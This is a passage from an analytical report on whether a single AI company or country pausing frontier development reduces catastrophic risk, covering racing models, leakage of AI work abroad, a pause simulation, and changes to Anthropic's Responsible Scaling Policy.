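| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
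| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

The median is 63 days. Small differences in score may be due to chance, and companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. The index also measures general ability rather than danger. Still, weeks or a few months seems a fair estimate of a single company's lead.

The delay grows when several leaders stop. In June 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, while Google's best scored 155.1. Epoch AI finds that the top score has been rising about 14 points a year, so Google's six-point gap equals roughly five months of progress. That may overstate how far behind Google was, because its model dated from February. If all American developers stopped, the next closest would be Chinese. Epoch AI puts Chinese developers' average lag since 2023 at seven months, ranging from four to fourteen.

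The value of a nine-week delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. If waiting a year halves the risk, as in one of Bostrom's cases, waiting nine weeks removes about 11% of it. If waiting a year removes only a tenth, nine weeks remove less than 2%. In the running example, the leader gives up 2 to prevent a loss of 100. In the first case, the probability of catastrophe would have to be at least 18% to justify waiting. In the second, it would have to exceed 100%, so waiting can't be justified. The claim that stopping changes nothing is therefore false, but for a single company with a short lead, the reduction in risk can be too small to justify stopping.

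### Would the replacement be more dangerous?

The calculation has to include both how long the system is delayed and who builds it instead, since the next developer may be more or less careful than the one that stopped. One developer's exit may also change how careful all the others can be.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. They found that extra teams can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Hostility between teams can also make disaster more likely and, more surprisingly, better information about each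 team's capability can too.

In one version of the model, the teams know each other's capabilities and regard a rival's victory as no better than disaster. A runner-up would then abandon all precautions if that let it win, so the leader can set its safety level only as high as its lead in capability. If *n* teams have capabilities scattered at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/(*n* + 1). These harsh assumptions therefore produce a high average probability of disaster: 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five.

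By the same arithmetic, the change in risk in this version depends on which team leaves. If the runner-up of three drops out, the leader's average advantage doubles and the risk falls from 75% to 50%. If the leader drops out, the risk stays at 75%, because the second team's average lead over the third is no larger than the leader's was over the second.

As the previous section showed, a developer's exit can raise the risk if that developer was more careful than the others. A company that leaves may also stop producing safety research and lose its influence over laws and industry practice. Grace reports a related argument by the blogger Scott Alexander that criticism from people who worry about safety mostly discourages the companies friendliest to them, so reckless companies build the AI first.

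A leader deciding whether to stop can weigh the delay it would gain against how much less careful its successor would be. Suppose the leader runs a 10% risk of catastrophe and its exit would gain nine weeks. If a year's waiting halves the risk, continuing is safer only if the successor's risk would be more than 11.3% without the extra nine weeks. If a year's waiting cuts the risk by only a tenth, that threshold falls to 10.2%. So when delays are this short, even a small advantage in care can justify continuing, provided that the leader would be first and that only the first system matters.

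Either condition could fail. With leads this short, a careful company that stays in the race may well lose, having added to the pressure on the winner. And if every developer's system poses its own danger, the careful company increases the total danger even if it comes second. Its safety research would still help if rivals used it, but the company could do much of that research without racing.

Grace explored this trade-off in a spreadsheet model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed and would handle success somewhat worse. The careful developer does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Half of its safety work carries over to the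 rival, and making the rival safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. This advantage would disappear if the rival ignored the research. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, but they show that having worse rivals isn't enough to make racing the right choice.

### The least worried developer decides

When several developers can each build a dangerous system on their own, the least worried one determines whether it gets built. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises even if everyone means well, because their estimates of the danger will differ and only one developer has to judge the risk low enough to go ahead.

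Suppose that building a system would do harm, with a value of −1. Each developer estimates the value with a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and builds the system if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would build it 16% of the time. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one builds it is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. If the five decided by majority vote, the chance that they would build it is 3%.

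The curse supports the first step of the replaceability argument, since when a worried developer drops out, the least worried one can still go ahead. But it also gives that developer a reason to doubt its own judgment. If others have looked at similar evidence and held back, the one that wants to go ahead has probably underestimated the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to what the group would decide instead of acting on their own estimate.

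Real developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are not independent, and five companies may amount to only two or three separate judgements. Their errors may also lean the same way, because a company that has spent billions on a system has a motive to find it safe. A majority vote among such companies would do little to correct that bias.

### When every developer uses the argument

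Suppose three developers each continue only because they expect the other two to continue. Their expectations are correct, but only because all three act on them. If they all rejected the argument, they would all stop, and its first premise would be false.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises this objection in a discussion of whole-brain emulations (computer simulations of human brains). A company might claim that it must mistreat emulations to keep up with competitors. If every company acted on that reasoning, they would create the competition they feared. The paper adds that a leading company has a special duty not to contribute to such a race.

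This doesn't show that one developer should stop while the others continue. Glover finds that the question "What if everyone did that?" gives little help. As the philosopher David Lyons had argued, a full description of the scientist's choice includes the fact that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Asking what would happen if everyone in that position accepted then gives the same answer as asking about the scientist alone. Leaving out what others will do can produce dangerous advice. A state might disarm because universal disarmament would be good, and be destroyed because no other state disarmed.

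Continuing while other developers hold back may also be unfair to them. Glover compares a man who makes others' work harder by letting them push a car uphill without him with a man who doesn't vote because his party will win anyway, which burdens nobody. A developer that continues is more like the first man, because it takes the other developers' customers and makes restraint more expensive for them. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, adds that unfairness may be wrong even when it makes nobody's burden heavier.

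The argument is also weak because it treats the behaviour of rivals as fixed. Glover describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same one. As people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Restraint among AI developers could spread or collapse in a similar way. The effect may be small and still matter. In the running example, a one in five chance of being followed halves the probability of catastrophe that a country needs to justify acting alone.

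The answer therefore depends heavily on what developers and governments believe about each other. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), informed and rational states would prefer mutual restraint in developing superintelligence and would race only if they believed that others would. *Against racing to AGI* likewise observes that if China and other rivals are not planning to build such systems quickly, there is no urgent need to race against them. Anyone who argues that someone else will build it anyway therefore needs some evidence of what those rivals intend.

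A developer that continues only because others would has no reason to oppose a rule that binds all of them. An American law could bind all American companies, but they could still argue that China would continue. Grace points out that this argument also works in reverse. If only China keeps the United States from accepting limits, then China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to agree.

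## When one country restricts AI, how much of the risk moves abroad?

If the United States restricted AI alone, its law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. The running example assumes that half of the work a country stops reappears elsewhere, which doubles the probability of catastrophe needed to justify acting alone. The real leakage rate depends on how easily training, people, money, customers and knowledge cross borders. It also depends on how fast foreign developers can progress once the leader stops producing new models for them to copy.

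### What could move, and what holds it back

A developer barred from training a model at home might rent computers abroad, unless the law binds the company wherever it works. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on companies that rent out computing power, warns that rules in one country could drive these companies and their customers to countries with weaker rules. Even the United States, with its large share of the market, runs this risk. The paper predicts that malicious users and high-risk projects would be among those that leave, so the displaced work could be more dangerous than average.

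*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that some users would turn to offshore providers and illicit suppliers, which are harder to audit. It predicts that fewer would do so if the government offered a legal alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services.

Companies have used the same argument against regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would push AI development to countries with minimal oversight. The paper disputes this and calls the supposed lawlessness of Chinese AI "largely a myth".

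AI development also has few places to move, because most countries cannot train or host the most capable models. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%, according to the Mint opinion column *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited in Just Security, put the American share at about 74%. The United States and its allies also control the manufacture of advanced chips, so they could refuse to sell those chips to countries without proper oversight.

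American rules already affect data centres in other countries. The US Department of Commerce recently tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu then reportedly postponed its releases, and the region now has more capacity than it can rent out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

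China cannot quickly replace the computing power it is unable to rent or import. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) finds that Chinese hardware is improving but still faces major bottlenecks. The AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* tentatively estimates that sanctions make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did.

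Researchers are free to move, but few have gone from American to Chinese developers. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them still did. Chinese developers pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. These figures come from a time when American companies were free to build the most advanced systems, and a long ban would remove one reason to work for them. A pause of a few months would leave researchers little time to move.

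A few people can still carry a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread through gossip, job changes and reconstruction from public information. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Investors who gave up on American developers would find a much smaller industry in China. Its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

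Some customers are already switching to cheaper Chinese models, even without a restriction. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a test in which seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, though OpenAI's budget model was almost as cheap as Qwen at $4.35. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model.

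A switch to Chinese models may bring their developers little money for training new ones. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and customers can download these "open-weight" models without paying the developer. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers this way. A pause on training would also leave existing American models on sale, so customers would have no immediate reason to switch.

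Knowledge is the hardest thing to contain. Governments cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Chinese developers also learn from closed American models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic found that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can distil them from that developer's models.

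Foreign companies may also follow a strict rule voluntarily, which is the reverse of leakage. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines whether companies outside the European Union will comply with its AI law, and whether other governments will copy it. Rules about products could spread this way, since a company may prefer to make one version for every market. A ban on training has less influence abroad, because a foreign company can obey the rules for the products it sells and still train any model at home.

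### How far behind are China and the open models?

The American lead limits how long the United States could hold back before a rival caught up. Epoch AI reports an average lead of seven months since 2023, and most estimates are close to that. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, and experts cited by Hindustan Times put it at three to six. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said it was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's figure, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

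The gap may now be growing. In November 2026 the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of this difference comes from a change in how the index works. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could reach nine months because of the stricter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. Anthropic argues that closing the remaining loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it would also benefit commercially if its rivals fell behind.

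The gap between the best American and Chinese models looks small when expressed as a percentage. On the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' preferences, it fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, according to a Stanford report cited in War on the Rocks. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3%. But a small difference in score can still take months to close, and a country deciding how long it can wait needs to know how many.

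Open-weight models are about as far behind closed ones as China is behind the United States, partly because many of the best open models are Chinese. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a country restricts its own developers, the same abilities might therefore appear within the year in a freely downloadable model, used by people no government supervises.

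All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Only the second figure, which is a forecast, shows how long the leader could pause before the follower catches up. It can be much longer than the first if the follower's speed depends on having a leader to follow.

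### Carbon leakage as a guide

Nobody appears to have measured a leakage rate for AI restrictions. The nearest well-studied case is climate policy, where the leakage rate is the rise in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut at home.

In *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2013), Branger and Quirion combined 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies. Leakage is the share of emissions cuts in the regulating countries that is offset by increases elsewhere. Without border adjustments, which charge imports for the carbon emitted in making them, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. With them, the average was 6%. These figures are predictions from economic models, not measurements of actual leakage.

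*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, reviews predictions of leakage and studies of what happened after the rules took effect. Predicted leakage was lower when the rules covered more of the world's emissions. The studies of actual effects found leakage in electricity trade between American states, and in investment that companies moved away from the European scheme and Chinese pilot schemes. The evidence on trade in goods was mixed.

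AI services are more like electricity than steel, because they cross borders by wire and one supplier's output can replace another's. A customer can change models in a day, while a manufacturer needs years to move a plant. These are reasons to expect more leakage from AI restrictions than from carbon rules.

Other differences between AI and carbon emissions suggest that less of the risk would move abroad. Few countries have the data centres to train a frontier model, whereas many can make steel. When one country burns less fuel, the world price falls and others burn more. Chips that American developers stopped buying could similarly become cheaper for their foreign rivals, but export controls can prevent those rivals from buying them. Foreign developers that learn from American models would also have less to learn from if those models stopped improving, whereas a foreign steelmaker keeps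 its know-how when a competitor closes.

The table shows the running example at different leakage rates, with the costs unchanged. The last column assumes the country does 75% of the dangerous work, which might be the United States' share if that work were spread in proportion to computing power.

| Leakage rate | Required probability with a 40% share | Required probability with a 75% share |
|---|---|---|
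| 50% (running example) | 20% | 10.7% |
| 25% (high carbon estimate) | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| 14% (average carbon estimate) | 11.6% | 6.2% |
| 5% (low carbon estimate) | 10.5% | 5.6% |
| −20% (foreign work slows down too) | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The country's share of the work matters as much as leakage. At the average leakage rate for carbon, a country with 75% of the work could justify acting alone at a risk of about 6%, within the range of survey medians for existential risk from AI. When leakage is low, a restriction can reduce the total risk even if some work moves to careless developers. At 14% leakage, it would increase the total risk only if the displaced work became more than seven times as dangerous.

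A negative rate is possible because Chinese progress partly depends on American progress. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. Drawing on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, the institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely.

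If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it by distillation, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or research would cost the United States part of its lead, though it would probably stay ahead, according to ChinaTalk. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that milder rules would cost the United States very little compared with its lead in computing power, which is worth one to two years. These are informed judgements, and the evidence on how much distillation contributes is limited.

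### Why a six-month lead can last 12 months

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned this dependence into a mathematical model. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. In the simplest version, its speed is

*a + δ × G*

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the fraction of that gap it closes each month by learning. When the leader is far ahead there is a lot to copy. As the gap narrows there is less, until only the follower's own research is left. If the leader stops when the gap is *G₀*, the time the follower needs to catch up is

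*T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G₀ / a*

The ratio *u* compares learning with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. When the ratio is 3.9, learning accounts for 80% of the follower's progress at that point, and a six-month lead takes 12 months to erase. The follower starts by closing about 17% of the original gap a month, which would erase the lead in six months if it continued, but it slows down as the gap narrows. It closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six.

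During those 12 months the follower makes only the progress it would otherwise have made in six. In this sense leakage is negative, because the leader's pause slows the follower too.

According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming, whose company is behind TikTok, reportedly made a similar point to staff: distilling Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to overtake. He banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models.

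The 12 months in Gan's model is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculates how much of the follower's progress must come from learning for the lead and the catch-up time to be consistent. The share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

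The less the follower relies on learning from the leader, the sooner it catches up if the leader pauses. In Gan's fuller model, where both countries' computing power keeps growing, learning from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If that share is only 41% and the lead is still six months, the follower catches up in 7.6 months. With no learning, it takes six months, or 4.4 months if it also has as much computing power as the leader.

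Defences against distillation could therefore help or hurt. If the follower learns from the leader half as fast but its own research is unchanged, it takes 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. The leader can then pause for longer, and the lowest probability of catastrophe it can reach by pausing falls from 29% to 18%. But if Chinese companies respond as ByteDance did, by putting more effort into their own research, they may become harder to stay ahead of.

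### What a pause by the leader achieves

At full speed, three quarters of the danger from Gan's leader falls in the last three of its 18 months of development.

A year of safety research at the normal rate therefore cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. During the pause, the leader also moves the half of its computing power that it had used for capabilities research into safety research, which makes its safety knowledge grow about twice as fast.

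If the first country to finish ends the danger from both, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as far as the 27% of a joint pause. Without a pause, the leader's systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points and the follower's for only 13, so having the follower pause too removes little more risk. When the leader restarts, the follower has just caught up, but at equal capability the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. The leader soon pulls away and finishes first, with far more safety knowledge than it would have had without the pause.

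Under these assumptions, the leader's pause in the running example removes 64% of the risk and a joint pause removes 66%. At costs of 2 and 1, the probabilities of catastrophe needed to justify them are 3.1% and 1.5%. The leader's pause therefore requires about twice the probability that a joint pause does, down from ten times before.

After month 12, the follower would overtake the leader if the leader kept waiting alone, but a joint pause can continue. The probability falls to 7% if both countries pause for 24 months and to 2.3% if they pause for 36. So the main advantage of an agreement in this model is that it allows a longer pause. Gan treats the separate problem of whether the two countries could keep such an agreement as a game between them.

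The 12-month limit is not absolute. Gan finds that a leader that waited 36 months while the follower advanced would be overtaken but still finish first, in month 39.6. By then the follower would have had the more capable systems for about two years, which few governments would accept. Gan gives no probability of catastrophe for that case.

To lower the risk much, a pause also has to produce safety research. If the leader devotes all its computing power to serving customers for 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 71%. The risk depends on the pace of development too. If going from automated engineering to superhuman science takes 36 months at full speed, a race ends in catastrophe 87% of the time, and the leader's best pause lowers this to 49%.

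### If the winner cannot end the danger

The result for the lone pause depends heavily on whether the winner can end the danger from its rival through some defensive intervention, and Gan explicitly assumes that it can. The rival might not accept being stopped, and if it were China, it would have nuclear weapons.

If each country instead remains dangerous until it has finished its own development, a race has a 99% probability of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers this only to 94%, and a 24-month joint pause lowers it to 79%. In the running example, a country acting alone would remove about 5% of the risk, and the probability of catastrophe would have to be at least 40% to justify its restriction.

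The high starting risk exaggerates this contrast, because people who escape one catastrophe are likely to face another. The leader's pause reduces the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe by about 40% even without a defensive intervention, and by nearly 80% with one. If every danger in the model were much smaller and nothing else changed, the pause would remove about those shares of the risk, and the required probability would be about 5% without the intervention and 2.5% with it.

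The follower's safety practices also make a large difference when both countries finish. With a 12-month pause by the leader, the probability would fall from 94% to 62% if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader instead of half as fast. It would fall to 47% if the follower kept its slower pace but adopted half of the leader's safety progress. A country that restricts its own developers therefore has a reason to let its safety research spread abroad, while guarding its methods for building more capable systems.

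Gan starts from a 75% probability that the leader alone, at full speed, causes a catastrophe. He takes this figure from an example that the AI Futures Project made up to illustrate its proposals. He is the paper's only author, and there is no sign that it has passed peer review. He reports using Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the results. Gan's model is most useful for showing which assumptions determine whether a country can achieve much alone.

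### Restrictions that help the rival catch up

In the same model, a domestic rule can backfire. The table lists the danger from each country separately and adds the two when both countries remain dangerous until they finish. Rounding makes some totals differ by a point from the sum of their parts.

| Leader's measure while the follower races | Total if the first to finish ends the danger | From the leader | From the follower | Total if both must finish |
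|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power for customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Ceiling on the monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older AI models in research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |

The ceiling on monthly risk and the rule about older models backfire because they slow the leader late, which gives a follower with less safety knowledge time to narrow the gap. Under the ceiling, the gap shrinks until the follower could close it in a month and a half.

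This conflicts with the advice of the AI Futures Project, which proposed both rules. It prefers to slow down late, because the risk is highest then and more capable AI can help with safety research. That reasoning is sound for a country with no close rival, but the project concedes that spending more time at lower levels of capability may be better when competitors can easily steal or distil a country's models.

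The result also depends on whether the limit loosens as the follower catches up. Gan's ceiling stays fixed, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax the limit if China accelerated. If both countries remain dangerous until they finish, neither rule makes the risk higher than in a race, but neither lowers it much.

Security can also affect how large a lead a country gives up by slowing down. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to stop a hostile state from stealing their models, so China might obtain a superhuman system soon after they built one. A country that slowed development while rapidly improving its security might therefore end up with a larger lead than if it had raced.

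A government can also require safety research without slowing the leader. In the last row of the table, the leader continues capabilities research at full speed and takes the computing power for safety from its customers. If the first to finish ends the danger, the probability falls from 80% to 57% and the leader keeps its advantage. But customers would have less American computing power to use and more reason to try a Chinese model.

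## What have AI companies promised and done when rivals kept going?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, with almost no exception for what its rivals might do. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all make some of their precautions depend on what other developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic have also halted parts of their work for days or weeks at a time, and these pauses provide early, limited evidence of what a company loses by stopping alone.

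### How Anthropic's promise to stop changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. If Anthropic could build a more powerful model but couldn't yet protect it well enough, it would pause training or delay the model's release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found only a narrow exception in the 2023 version. Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

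The second version, from October 2024, had a wider exception. If another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its models would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

So the promise was partly conditional well before 2026, but the condition was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. This is one person's recollection, but Mowshowitz also quotes a public comment in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very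 clear.

Anthropic could also change its rules when it had to meet them. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. That month it also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal one and that the main dangers at this level did not come from theft.

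Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

| | Versions 1 and 2 (2023–2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | No general promise to pause |
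| If rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own (a narrow exception at first, wider from 2024) | Anthropic keeps a lower basic level and adds to it if it leads or if rivals are careful |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3, whatever others do |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own future standard | A recommendation for the industry |
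| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic gave up its promise to add much stronger safeguards before going further, but as Williams and Freund point out, it did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, but only for "highly capable" models. In February, this meant a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July, a model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. A model does not meet the second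 test if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

In one of the two situations, Anthropic has a clear lead, meaning it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. This fits Gan's results for a leading country. But other companies have recently taken a median of 63 days to match the leading model, so Anthropic would rarely have that evidence.

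In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. This condition is demanding because it covers every such competitor. If there were five and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five would meet it would be only 33%.

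That leaves out the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it described this as mostly a clarification.

Anthropic must publish a report if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high but continues in a close race, partly because other companies' models would pose the danger anyway. The report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to promote regulation. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve it. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to continue quietly, but they do not make the model safer.

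### The case for changing the promise

Anthropic relies mainly on the replaceability argument, and adds that a pause by a careful company would make matters worse because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. This position is at least consistent with the break-even rule, under which a company with a small share of the work has no reason to stop alone.

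When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but that two and a half years of experience had shown the tests to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Even a large laboratory trial gave an unclear answer, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it was finished.

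Some of the stricter safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of security for models, meant to stop the most capable states, is not currently achievable. RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends it by arguing that nobody can yet write reliable conditions for a pause, so a rigid rule could force a company into a serious mistake. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. He doesn't rule out a pause by Anthropic alone and has written privately about when it would be right, but he opposes promising one in advance.

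Karnofsky also expects that a lone pause would do little to warn others. In his view, some companies close behind Anthropic would treat it as an opportunity, and policymakers would think the company deluded. He adds that a truce proposal is more credible from a front-runner than from a company that has already dropped out. In the terms of the running example, he expects high leakage and a low chance that others would follow. He may be right, but he works for a company that would lose a great deal by pausing, and no leading developer had tested his prediction with a long voluntary halt.

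Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They compare three options for Anthropic once it reached a level it couldn't make safe alone: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use its exception, or drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They consider the third option the best, and think the second would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much danger its models added. Even before the change, they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

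Williams and Freund still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have moved governments to act. A report that concludes the risk is unacceptable but still justifies a release would cause much less alarm. If only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, they think it should campaign harder for binding rules. They also suggest modest promises it could keep whatever others do, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals.

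### What a dropped promise does to the next one

Mowshowitz accepts that it is better to withdraw a promise in advance than to break it silently when the time comes. But he objects that people relied on Anthropic's promise, and that some chose to work for the company or support it because of such assurances. He thinks the reversal makes it harder for companies to trust each other in future, and for companies and governments to trust each other. He also expects it to leave other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

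It was also the second disappointment of this kind. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls people at Anthropic telling him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and then, after it did, pointing to the scaling policy as the reason to trust it. People dispute whether Anthropic formally made the earlier promise, but a rival deciding how much to rely on its next one will take both episodes into account.

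In the running example, if a rival's estimate of the defection odds rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after such a reversal, the probability of catastrophe it needs to justify joining a restriction rises from 3.4% to 6.2%. The same applies to every other company's promises if people conclude that no company will keep its promises when doing so becomes difficult.

The size of the damage depends on what people believed before the change. Those who already thought Anthropic would not pause, like Williams and Freund, learned little from it. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force Anthropic to pause, and the market's probability was near zero when Mowshowitz wrote. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise.

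Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replies that the company misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026, and that the new commitments carry some weight because outsiders can check more of them. The second point is fair. A promise to publish a report every few months is easy to keep, and everyone can see whether the report appears. The old promise mattered most in a situation that had not yet arisen, so nobody could learn from experience whether Anthropic would keep it.

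### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

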